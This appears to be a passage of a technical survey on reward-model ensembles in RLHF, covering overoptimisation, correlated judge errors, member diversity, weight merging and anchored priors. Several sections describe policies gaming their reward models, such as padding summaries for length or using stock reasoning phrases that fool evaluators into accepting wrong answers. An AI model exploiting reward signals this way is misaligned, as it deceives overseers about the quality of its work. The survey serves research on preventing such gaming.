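The rise in lists appeared with three of the five members and with the ensemble, while the change in news summaries appeared with all members. A short summary without figures makes few claims that could be wrong, so it can score well on factual support while giving the reader very little information. Ensembles improved only slightly on single models in this task. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that brevity raised reward so easily that every member led the policy to write shorter summaries.

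### Falling agreement and common habits

Yet the reward models agreed less as the same kind of training went on. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five Reddit summaries per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell most when the KL penalty was weak. It seems odd that the members disagree more while they all reward the same habits.

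The two findings are compatible because the rankings compare five summaries from the same policy at the same step. If all five are long, each gets nearly the same undeserved bonus for length, and the bonus has no effect on their order. The order then depends on smaller differences, and the members may well disagree about those.

Suppose that, before training, the members' scores for the five summaries share a component with variance 3, and each member's individual error has variance 1. The correlation between two members is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Training makes the summaries more alike, so the shared variance falls to 1 and the correlation falls to 0.5. Meanwhile, every member may have added 2 points to all five scores because of the summaries' length, without changing the correlation. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this explanation. The correlation probably also falls because the policy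 exploits errors in the reward model it is trained against that the other models don't share.

An auditor can remove constant offsets by subtracting each member's average score for a prompt, which is safe if the responses are varied. If they are all lists, and one member gives lists a bonus of 3 while another gives them 1, the subtraction also removes that disagreement. Including some responses from the starting policy in the average keeps the disagreement visible.

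### Extrapolation far from the data

Members can share an error on unfamiliar responses even if they were all correct on the training data, because they may all extrapolate the same trend too far. People who compared Reddit summaries slightly favoured longer ones. A reward model that learns "longer is better" is right over the range of lengths in the data, but nothing in the data shows where the rule stops holding.

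An ensemble might have five members that score a summary by its length alone, with slopes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 per unit of length. The training comparisons cover lengths up to about 1. True quality is L(4 − L)/3, where L is the length, so it peaks at L = 2 and falls to zero at L = 4.

| Length | Average score | Standard deviation across members | True quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
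| 1 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.28 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.57 | 0 | 4.0 |

The spread among the members grows outside the data, as it should, but it measures only how much their slopes differ. The scores are too high because every member extends the line beyond the data. At a length of 4, subtracting one standard deviation from the average would still give a worthless summary a score of 3.4. A policy would keep preferring longer summaries unless the penalty exceeded about seven standard deviations.

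Eisenstein and colleagues explain these shared errors with an earlier finding that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the choice between two outcomes is close, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can move a policy into regions where all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They think other uncertainty methods that ignore distance from the training data may fail in the same way, including dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to get varied predictions.

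The lists are harder to explain by extrapolation. About 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected replies contained lists, so the comparisons show no overall preference for them. Members may have learned to reward something that lists tend to have, such as an orderly structure, but this is a guess. Counting features in the preferred and rejected replies would have revealed the slight preference for length but nothing unusual about lists.

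### Correlated errors across model families

Several studies since 2025 have found that language models from different companies make strongly correlated errors when they answer questions or act as judges. An ensemble built from such models might therefore still have shared errors, even though its members' training data and methods differ more than those of five copies of T5.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Pairs of models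 from the same company agreed more often on their errors. So did more accurate pairs, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for a shared company and, where they knew it, a shared architecture.

Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so models would agree on them more often than random choice predicts. Mislabelled questions could also add to the agreement, since good models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. These objections weaken the case that the models share a flaw, but they matter less for an ensemble, because a response that every member overrates causes trouble whatever the reason.

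*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result using a different measure, which compares models' full answer probabilities and subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. Across 130 models, those with higher accuracy made more similar mistakes, even in comparisons between models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

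Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This is only a correlation, since they did not manipulate similarity directly. But if the same holds for reward models, an ensemble built from models much like the policy would tend to overlook the policy's typical mistakes.

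The effective number of members converts these correlations into a number of independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority label from 100 people as the right answer to each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 2.6.

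All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the questions (5.1 per cent), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 37 per cent of the time. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning of error in Kohli's data, but unanimity did not guarantee a correct answer.

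Mixing judges from different model families reduced error correlation only a little. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of 0.44, and pairs from different families had 0.39. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli also weighted the judges by their accuracy, which requires some correct labels, but this recovered almost none of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

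Many of Kohli's questions are deliberately ambiguous, and on those the human majority may be no more correct than the judges. But even on questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes. It was worth 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses, the task closest to a reward model's work. The majority vote was right 92.7 per cent of the time on that test, compared with 95.5 per cent for the best single judge.

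These figures come from fixed questions, with no policy searching for the judges' mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained such a policy, a small Qwen model, on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average verdict of four evaluators: the model being trained and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Each evaluator read a solution and gave the log probability that the answer was correct. Accuracy rose at first but later collapsed while the reward kept rising, as it had with a single evaluator. The policy had found stock phrases of reasoning that led most of the evaluators to rate answers as correct even when they were wrong. The evaluators were small general-purpose models answering one yes-or-no question, so accuracy might take longer to collapse with fitted reward models.

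Outside evidence worked better, even in small amounts. In other runs, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into the evaluator's prompt for some problems. With answers in 10 per cent of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable through extended training, and with 1 per cent it declined only slightly. The logarithm in the reward may partly explain this. If an evaluator given the right answer assigns a wrong one a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, the reward for it is −9.2. Averaged over 100 problems, that lowers the policy's reward by about 0.09 per problem, roughly what it would gain by raising an uninformed evaluator's confidence from 90 to 99 per cent.

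## Choosing members that differ

Members of an ensemble can disagree only about what they learned separately. If they share a pretrained network or a set of labels, the errors in it affect every member's score. Builders therefore have to choose which parts of training to repeat for each member, and the most useful parts to repeat tend to be the most expensive. Afrin and Shihab interpret existing experiments as showing that ensembles help most when their members differ before reward fine-tuning begins.

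### Separate heads on one network

The cheapest ensemble is one language model with several reward heads, each a small final layer that outputs its own score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, counted what the alternatives cost. If the network has M parameters, a head has L and a LoRA adapter has A, then k members need M + kL parameters as heads, M + kL + kA as adapters with heads, and k(M + L) as separate models. For five members built on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, at two bytes per parameter, this comes to:

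| Five members | Memory for weights | Runs of the network per response |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one network | 14.0 GB | 1 |
| Adapters on one network | 14.2 GB | 5 |
| Separate models | 70 GB | 5 |

The figure in the adapter row comes from *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), where the adapter ensemble trained 1.25 per cent as many parameters as Llama 2 contains. Adapters save memory but little scoring time, because each one changes the computation inside the network, so the network has to run once per member. Members that differ only in their heads share the network up to its last layer, so it runs once for all of them.

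Linear heads on a shared network all score answers using the same features. They can give different weights to a feature such as length, but if the network produces identical features for a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, each head gives both answers the same score.

*RewardUQ* found that model size and the starting checkpoint had the largest effects on performance, and that most earlier work could have benefited from a checkpoint already tuned for reward modelling. However, all the heads then inherit any errors introduced by that tuning.

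*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence in favour of heads. They put three linear heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model (an older Meta family), trained the network together with the heads, and compared this ensemble with one made of three separate reward models of the same size. Both ensembles used the lowest of their three scores as the reward, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model scored the policies. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The heads did better, and about as well as the separate models.

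The heads also took much less compute to train. They needed one pass through the comparisons, while the separate models needed three each, or nine in all. When trained for only one pass each, the separate models no longer prevented overoptimisation.

Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether the heads disagreed more where their error was larger. Training several heads together may simply have produced a better reward model, which would improve the policy even if the heads' disagreement did not indicate error.

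### Separate adapters

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices, BA, to a network's weights. Training usually starts with A random and B zero, so every adapter begins with no effect. Members with different adapters therefore start as the same network with different heads, and any difference inside the network has to develop during training.

Zhang and colleagues found that adapters performed poorly on a network that had never learned to predict rewards. They therefore first trained the whole network with three heads on one set of comparisons, then gave each ensemble member its own adapter and trained the adapters on another set. The first stage makes the adapters work, but all the members share the errors it introduces.

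Policies trained with this ensemble scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 4.20 for policies trained with heads alone. The reported uncertainties were 0.12 and 0.10, so the gap of 0.15 is about as large as its uncertainty. In best-of-n sampling with up to 200 candidates, adapters did as well as three separate models.

Zhai and colleagues were less satisfied with plain adapters. Their five-member ensemble on Llama 2, with scores averaged, picked the preferred reply 71.0 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for one fully tuned model. In their summarisation task, however, the spread of the scores was a poor warning of overoptimisation. It increased quickly as the policy's KL divergence rose from 0 to 50, which made good summaries hard to tell from the overoptimised ones that appeared between roughly 50 and 100. The researchers attributed this to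 a lack of diversity and added a training term that makes the adapters differ more.

### Fine-tuning seeds and bootstrap samples

The next step up is to fine-tune the whole network separately for each member. Running these jobs one after another takes longer but doesn't increase peak memory use. Reinforcement learning is harder because the reward models have to fit in memory alongside the policy. Zhang and colleagues could not load three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models during policy training, so they tested that ensemble only with best-of-n.

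The extra computation needed to pretrain models separately exposes more of the gain that is peculiar to one model. In a best-of-64 experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, one reward model picked Reddit summaries and other models scored its choices. Models with different pretraining measured about 76 per cent of the gain that the picking model measured, while models that shared its pretraining but not its fine-tuning seed measured 89 per cent. Changing the pretraining seed therefore exposed about 24 per cent of the gain as peculiar to the picking model, compared with only about 11 per cent for changing the fine-tuning seed. For assistant replies, with 32 candidates, the figures were 19 and 11 per cent.

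Models with the same pretraining also make the same choices more often. Two of the 3-billion-parameter models chose the same summary out of 64 in 43 per cent of cases when they had the same pretraining, and in 26 per cent when they had different pretraining. Models choosing at random would agree in under 2 per cent of cases.

Bootstrap sampling also makes the members' training data differ. For each member, Gleave and Irving randomly gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0 and kept those weights for all epochs. Anyone copying the method should do the same, since drawing new weights each epoch would gradually expose every member to all the comparisons. If five members differ only in their random seeds, one mislabelled comparison affects all of them. With these weights, it reaches all five only 1 time in 32, and otherwise the members that weren't trained on it can disagree with the rest.

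When each member is trained on a sample of half the comparisons, a bias found throughout the labels, such as a general preference for confident answers, remains in every sample. Each member also learns from less data, which may make it less accurate. However, the method needs no extra memory and also works with heads and adapters.

Reward models trained on completely separate samples still share a pretrained network. In an earlier experiment discussed by Eisenstein and colleagues, researchers trained two reward models on non-overlapping sets of comparisons, then used one to train a policy and the other to check it. The two scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this check probably understated the problem, because both reward models shared the same pretraining data.

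### Separate pretraining runs

Ensemble members pretrained with different seeds learn different features, even though they have the same architecture, pretraining corpus and human comparisons.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured the benefit by using each kind of reward model to pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries. The table gives the percentage of picks that beat the starting policy's summaries according to their larger T5 evaluator. Each ensemble has five members and averages their scores.

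| Reward model | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| Different fine-tuning seeds | 70.0 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| Different pretraining seeds | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 |

At the largest model size, ensembles whose members had different fine-tuning seeds raised the win rate by 2 points over a single model, while those with different pretraining seeds raised it by 4.7. Varying the pretraining seed probably helped more because separately pretrained members share fewer mistakes, so averaging their scores cancels more of the error.

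The table also helps in deciding how to use a fixed amount of memory. Five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters each, 3.9 billion in total, did about as well as one model of 3 billion. Five fine-tuned copies of one 770-million-parameter model did worse than the 3-billion-parameter model, at 81.4 against 85.3 per cent. A builder who wants only better summaries might therefore choose a larger reward model, but an ensemble also provides a spread of scores.

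The extra benefit of separate pretraining was less consistent elsewhere. With PaLM 2 as the judge, it was significant for best-of-n on Reddit summaries, but not on assistant replies. In reinforcement learning on summaries with the weakest KL penalty, the evaluator's average reward at 770 million parameters was 1.43 for a single model, 1.56 for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 2.04 for one with different pretraining seeds. At 3 billion parameters, the two ensembles scored almost the same, 2.36 and 2.37, compared with 1.73 for the single model.

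On the factuality task, the two kinds of ensemble differed little, probably because every member rewarded short summaries whatever its seed.

Few developers can afford to pretrain a modern language model five times. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained T5 models, so others can repeat the experiment without pretraining their own, but the largest has only 3 billion parameters.

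### Other model families and other data

Builders can get separately pretrained networks more cheaply by using ones that different developers have already released. They still have to pay for fine-tuning and for the memory to run all the networks. These networks may differ in architecture and pretraining text as well as in seed, although the text often overlaps.

Figures on how much this helps are scarce for reward models, so the estimate here comes from language models answering questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 across families. By the formula in the previous section, five members with those correlations are worth 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 independent ones. Most of the improvement came from using different models, and drawing them from different families added a little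 more.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) found a larger gap among 17 models that answer questions about images, with correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Even so, the 17 models together were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

Difference also helps little if the members are weak. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) compared ways of choosing language models for an ensemble. Taking the five most accurate gave an error rate of 17.0 per cent. A method that also accounted for how the models' errors relate selected strong models from OpenAI, Alibaba, Moonshot and Google, and reached 16.3 per cent. A simpler rule that penalised redundancy added the model ranked eleventh for accuracy as the third member, and the ensemble's error levelled off around 17.3 per cent. For reward models, a sensible procedure is to drop candidates that are clearly less accurate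 on held-out comparisons, then choose members with low error correlation from the rest.

Members from different sources usually score on different scales. If one member's rewards vary five times as much as another's, the first will dominate both the average and the spread. Centring removes constant offsets but not this difference in scale. To correct this, the builder can divide each member's centred scores by their standard deviation on a fixed set of responses from the starting policy, and keep the same divisors throughout training.

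Reward models from different families can still learn the same labelling mistakes if they all train on one set of comparisons. Only comparisons from other labellers, or collected under other instructions, can expose those mistakes. The resulting spread in the members' scores is harder to interpret, because two groups of labellers may want different things. More data would then help each member estimate its own group's preferences more precisely without bringing the scores together, so the spread would no longer measure epistemic uncertainty alone.

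### Merging the members into one model

Some methods train varied members and then merge them into one reward model, which takes no more compute to run than a single member. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) trains several reward models from one fine-tuned language model, using different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates, and then takes a plain average of their weights instead of their scores. In one variant, the members also start from different checkpoints of the same earlier fine-tuning run.

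Averaging the weights of reward models works when they share their pretraining, because they stay close enough for the average to remain a good network. It fails for networks trained from scratch, so a builder who pretrains members separately to make them more varied can't merge them this way.

Ramé and colleagues use a simplified model to explain how weight averaging differs from score averaging. Suppose each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging many members' scores makes the feature's contribution proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p², because the feature has to appear both in the averaged network and in the averaged final layer.

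| Feature | Share of runs that learn it | Weight when averaging scores | Weight when averaging weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk from a few bad labels | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Useful feature | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Flaw that every run learns | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

WARM strongly suppresses the quirk, which fits the finding that it memorised fewer corrupted labels than score averaging did. But the universal flaw keeps its full weight, and that weight even increases relative to the useful feature's. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on summary length, the merged model probably will too.

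In the WARM summarisation experiments, a policy trained with six merged reward models beat one trained with the best single model 79.4 per cent of the time. The judge was the same PaLM model that had labelled the training comparisons, so it would have missed mistakes in its own labels. The comparison with score averaging is also limited because the computation required restricted that ensemble to two members, though WARM also did better when both methods used two.

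In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) merge parts of a network instead of whole reward models. They copy some of its feed-forward layers into eight "experts" each. One expert is always active and supplies 75 per cent of the layer's output. For each token, a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven to supply the rest. After the model is trained on human comparisons, a weighted average merges each set of experts back into one ordinary layer. The always-active expert keeps its 75 per cent weight, and a short calibration on 1,000 comparisons sets the weights of the others.

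On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, Fu and Xue measured these costs:

| Reward model | Training time | Time to score 32 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Single | about 1 hour | 0.38 s |
| Four-member ensemble | about 4 hours | 1.54 s |
| UMM-RM | about 2 hours | 0.38 s |

The evidence on quality is mixed. A small GPT model compared responses from policies trained with UMM-RM and with the four-member ensemble's average score. UMM-RM won 22.0 per cent of comparisons and lost 17.6 per cent when six experts were active during training, but won only 11.8 per cent and lost 17.1 per cent when four were active. The rest were ties. Fu and Xue also report large gains over a single reward model, but on one test of helpfulness the single model picked the preferred reply only 44.6 per cent of the time, which is below chance.

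WARM and UMM-RM both return a single score, so the finished model doesn't show how much its members' scores differ. Developers who use WARM can still measure this by keeping the original members and occasionally running each one on a sample of the policy's responses. This isn't possible with UMM-RM, because its experts are layers inside one network and never produce separate rewards.

### Choices by budget

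The costs below are for k members, relative to one reward model.

| Budget | Choice | What members still share | What their spread can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and scoring time for one model | Separate heads, with bootstrap samples | All features, most of the training | Doubt about how much known features should count |
| Memory for one model, k times the scoring time | Separate adapters, with bootstrap samples | The frozen network and any joint first stage | Some differences in features, often too few without a diversity term |
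| Memory, training and scoring time for k models | Separate fine-tuning, with bootstrap samples | Pretraining and labelling habits | Accidents of fine-tuning and isolated bad labels |
| The same, plus work to match scales | Released networks from different families | Labelling habits, some pretraining text | Many errors specific to one pretrained network |
| The same, plus new comparisons | Different families and different labellers | Mistakes common to most models or people | Some labelling errors, mixed with real differences in preference |
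| k pretraining runs as well | Different pretraining seeds | Architecture, source of text, labels | Errors that depend on the pretraining seed |
| Extra training, but scoring time for one model | WARM or UMM-RM | One merged set of weights | Nothing at run time |

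## Anchoring each member to its own random prior

Members chosen to start out different can still become alike in training, because ordinary weight decay pulls them all toward zero wherever the comparisons give no information. Prior anchoring instead pulls each member toward its own fixed random draw. The two main methods are anchored ensembles, which penalise the distance between a member's weights and its own random weights, and randomised prior functions, which add the output of a fixed random network to the member's output.

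Both methods imitate Bayesian statistics. A prior is a distribution over plausible answers before any data arrive, and the posterior is that distribution after it has been updated on the data. Ideally, the members would be samples from the posterior. They would then agree where the data determine the reward and vary as widely as the prior where there are no data.

### Anchored ensembles

Pearce and colleagues proposed the anchored loss in 2018. For the linear reward heads described earlier, with feature differences δᵢ and an anchor aⱼ for member j, it becomes

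Lⱼ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−w·δᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w − aⱼ‖².

The builder draws each aⱼ once, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and never changes it. Setting the gradient to zero gives

wⱼ* = aⱼ + (1/(λn)) Σᵢ σ(−wⱼ*·δᵢ) δᵢ.

A trained head is therefore its own anchor plus a weighted sum of the feature differences in the data. If no pair's responses differ along some direction, the sum contributes nothing there and the head keeps its anchor's weight exactly.

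In the earlier example, one feature measured how well a response answers the question and the other how much of it is a table, and no training pair varied the table feature. With the old starting weights as anchors and λ = 0.01, the two heads end up as follows:

| Head | Anchor | Decay toward zero | Decay toward the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 1.0) | (1.31, 0) | (1.33, 1.0) |
| B | (−0.5, −1.0) | (1.31, 0) | (1.28, −1.0) |

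The anchored heads nearly agree about answer quality, which the comparisons covered. But for an answer with three units of table, head A adds three points and head B subtracts three. The disagreement part of the entropy calculation is now 0.50 instead of zero, so a system that searches for pairs worth labelling would find this pair.

Heads trained without weight decay would keep the same spread about tables if they started from these weights. Anchoring can also restrain the weights that the data affect without losing the spread elsewhere. It works from any starting point because, in a direction without data, a weight moves toward its anchor as fast as ordinary weight decay would shrink it toward zero. In *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020) got better results when they started members from weights other than their anchors.

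### Nine noisy observations

Anchors preserve the right spread where there are no data, but too little where there are some. Suppose a single unknown weight has a prior variance of 1, and we measure it nine times, each with independent noise of variance 1. The posterior variance is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

An anchored member minimises Σᵢ(yᵢ − w)² + (w − aⱼ)², which gives

wⱼ = (Σᵢ yᵢ + aⱼ)/10.

Only aⱼ differs between members, so their variance is 1/100, or 0.01, which is ten times too small. The noise in the nine measurements shifts every member by the same amount, so their spread doesn't include that error.

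The remedy is to give each member its own copy of the measurements, with fresh noise of variance 1 added to every yᵢ. The numerator then has variance 9 + 1 = 10 across members, and dividing by 100 gives the correct 0.1. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that combining noisy measurements with random priors produces exact posterior samples for any linear model with normal noise and a normal prior.

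Anchors and noisy targets supply spread in different places:

| Observations | True posterior variance | Anchors alone | Noisy targets alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

Anchors alone therefore lead to false confidence near the data. After nine observations, an interval of two standard deviations either side of the members' average should contain the true weight about 95 per cent of the time. With anchors alone, the interval is so narrow that it does so only 47 per cent of the time.

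Noisy targets correct the spread, but they don't make the average more accurate. In a very large ensemble, the average has an error variance of 0.1 with or without them. With five members, it is 0.12 with noisy targets and 0.102 without, because averaging five members doesn't remove all of the added noise.

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues derived the general rule for models in which the prior and the likelihood are both normal. If the prior is equally wide in all directions and the data leave a fraction r of the prior variance in some direction, an ensemble that uses only anchors leaves a fraction r². The two fractions are equal only when r is 1, meaning that the data give no information about the direction, or 0, meaning that they determine it completely.

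Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution can also correct the spread, but the right width depends on how much the data constrain each direction. In the nine-observation example, anchors with a variance of 10 would restore the posterior variance of 0.1. In directions without data, the same anchors would give a variance of 10 instead of the correct 1. Working out the right width for each direction in advance is impractical for a neural network.

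Human comparison labels record only which response won, so small Gaussian noise can't be added to them. The practical substitute is to resample the comparisons for each member, as Gleave and Irving did, but this is only approximate, especially where there are few comparisons.

### Tests far from the data and close to it

Experiments on image classifiers fit this pattern. Pearce and colleagues trained ensembles of five small networks to recognise items of clothing, then counted how often each ensemble was at least 90 per cent confident about images of other kinds:

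| Test images | No weight decay | Decay toward zero | Decay toward anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, as in training | 73.3% | 63.4% | 63.1% |
| Unseen images closest to the training set | 58.1% | 42.9% | 45.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Noise | 4.5% | 14.3% | 0.6% |

Anchoring helped most on images that were nothing like clothing. On the closest unfamiliar images, it did slightly worse than ordinary weight decay. The result was similar for text. Ensembles trained on film reviews were highly confident about 4.9 per cent of Reuters texts with anchors and 5.1 per cent with ordinary weight decay. During training, a policy moves away from the reward model's data gradually, so it reaches nearby unfamiliar responses first.

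On standard regression datasets, anchored ensembles predicted better than ordinary ones on the three with the least noise, but no better on the three with the most. On the noisiest datasets, the ordinary ensembles had an advantage because they also modelled how the noise varied. Still, preference labels are noisy, so these datasets are probably the better guide to reward modelling.

In the 2018 work, Pearce and colleagues found that anchoring did no better than an ordinary ensemble in a simulated pole-balancing game. They suspected that protection against overfitting helped little in a game without noise. This explanation fits poorly with the later regression results, where the gains came on the least noisy data.

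### Randomised prior functions

Osband and colleagues put the random draw in the output instead of the weights. To build K members, their algorithm repeats four steps K times:

1. Give a trainable network fₖ random starting weights.
2. Make a perturbed copy of the data, by adding noise or resampling.
3. Draw a second random network pₖ, the prior function, and freeze it.
4. Train fₖ so that the sum fₖ + pₖ fits the perturbed data.

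Each member's score is the sum of its trainable network's output and its prior function's output, both in training and in use. For a reward model, this sum replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the prior function puts the preferred response two points behind the other, and the comparisons support a lead of 1.4 points. The trainable network then has to learn a lead of 3.4 points. For responses unlike any in the data, the network has had no training to cancel the prior function, so the members' scores continue to differ.

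For linear models, this is equivalent to the anchored ensemble. If the prior function has weights aⱼ and the trainable part has weights v, their sum has weights w = aⱼ + v. Ordinary weight decay on v penalises ‖v‖², which equals ‖w − aⱼ‖².

This equivalence does not hold for deep networks. Osband and colleagues found that added prior functions significantly outperformed anchored weights in deep reinforcement learning. They suggest stating the prior on the outputs because a network has very many weights but few outputs. Starting weights also affect how well a network trains, and with a separate prior function the builder can choose them solely to improve training.

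They also explain why resampling can't replace a prior. An agent that has never received a reward has only zeros to resample, so every member may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. The equivalent in a reward model is a feature that never differs between the responses being compared. Dropout has a different weakness. Osband and colleagues proved that duplicating the whole dataset doesn't change its spread, so extra observations of the same kind don't reduce it.

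An epistemic neural network generalises the idea by taking a second input z, called the epistemic index. Developers sample several values of z to get several predictions for the same response. Diaz-Bone and colleagues write the network as f(x, z) + g(x, z), where f is trainable and g is a fixed prior. If z is a member's number, this is an ensemble with randomised prior functions. Some reward-model papers also use the term "epistemic neural network" for ensembles that anchor their weights and have no separate g.

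### The anchored loss for reward heads

*RewardUQ* applies anchoring to 20 small reward heads on a frozen language model. Each head has two layers of 128 units. For a head with d weights θ, starting weights θ₀ and n comparisons, the loss is

(1/n) Σ −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + (λ/d)‖θ − θ₀‖² + (γ/n) Σ (r⁺ + r⁻)²,

where r⁺ and r⁻ are its rewards for the preferred and the other response. The middle term ties the head to its own random starting weights, and the last is the centring term. Training minimises the average of this loss over the heads.

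The formula includes no resampling, so every head trains on the same comparisons. The nine-observation calculation suggests that this will make the spread between heads too small near the data, although the calculation is exact only for linear models. Giving each head its own comparison weights would add little compute.

Centring can also destroy part of the spread that anchoring preserves. In the two-feature example, suppose both responses contain one unit of table in half the training pairs, and neither does in the other half. No comparison then shows whether people like tables. The centring term still makes the heads agree more closely about them, because it pushes the total reward of every pair toward zero and so penalises any head that scores pairs with tables higher or lower than pairs without them. If the centring weight γ is 0.01 and the anchor term is as before, the gap between the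 two heads' table weights shrinks from 2.0 to about 0.4.

A small γ reduces this side effect. A builder can avoid it by omitting the term and instead subtracting each member's prompt averages after training.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same loss in a system that chooses which responses to label. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote candidate responses, and the system used the average and spread of the anchored heads' scores to pick two for a language model judge to compare. The system retrained the heads after every 64 prompts and reduced the anchor penalty exponentially over the run, because the researchers expected large gradients to threaten the heads' diversity mainly at the start.

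The researchers then trained a separate reward model on the comparisons each selection method collected. One method ignored predicted quality and chose the pair whose preference was most uncertain, based on the heads' spread. The resulting reward model scored 0.297 above the untrained baseline on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as insignificant, so using the spread alone brought no clear gain. A method that used both the average and the spread to look for large differences in quality reached 0.339. The experiment compared selection methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring.

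### Prior scale and penalty strength

The scale of the prior, τ, should determine the strength of the penalty. For the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over n comparisons, the matching value in the linear formula is

λ = 1/(nτ²).

The earlier value of 0.01 is therefore right for 100 comparisons and τ = 1. With 10,000 comparisons, it should fall to 0.0001. The penalty loses influence as the data grow, but in directions without data it still has no competition, so given enough training the member still returns to its anchor. (For regression, Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues set the penalty to the noise variance divided by the prior variance.)

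It is easier to choose τ by its effect on rewards than by its effect on weights. Before training, a linear head's reward difference for a pair has a standard deviation of τ‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the feature difference. If that standard deviation is 1, a head one standard deviation from zero predicts a 73 per cent preference. If it is 5, such a head predicts 99 per cent, and most members are nearly certain without any training. A builder can score some pairs from the starting policy with untrained heads and adjust τ until the predictions look reasonable.

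Young objected that when the spread comes from starting weights, its size depends on an arbitrary setting in the code. This also applies to anchors, but there the builder chooses the setting deliberately and can check it against labelled responses.

A large τ makes the ensemble's average reward noisier, because averaging doesn't remove the random priors completely. If the priors have a standard deviation of 1 on an unfamiliar response, the noise left in the average has a standard deviation of 0.45 with five members and 0.22 with 20. A policy trained on the average will favour responses on which this noise happens to be high.

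Mismatched penalties can fail in either direction. Suppose the nine observations from the earlier example average 2, and the builder multiplies the correct penalty by some factor while still drawing anchors with variance 1:

| Penalty relative to the correct one | Expected average of the members | Standard deviation across members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
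| 81 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

With the strongest penalty, the members have the largest spread even though they have learned almost nothing from the data. This ensemble would pass a check for collapse but have poor accuracy on held-out comparisons. A builder who strengthens the penalty should therefore stop when held-out loss starts to rise.

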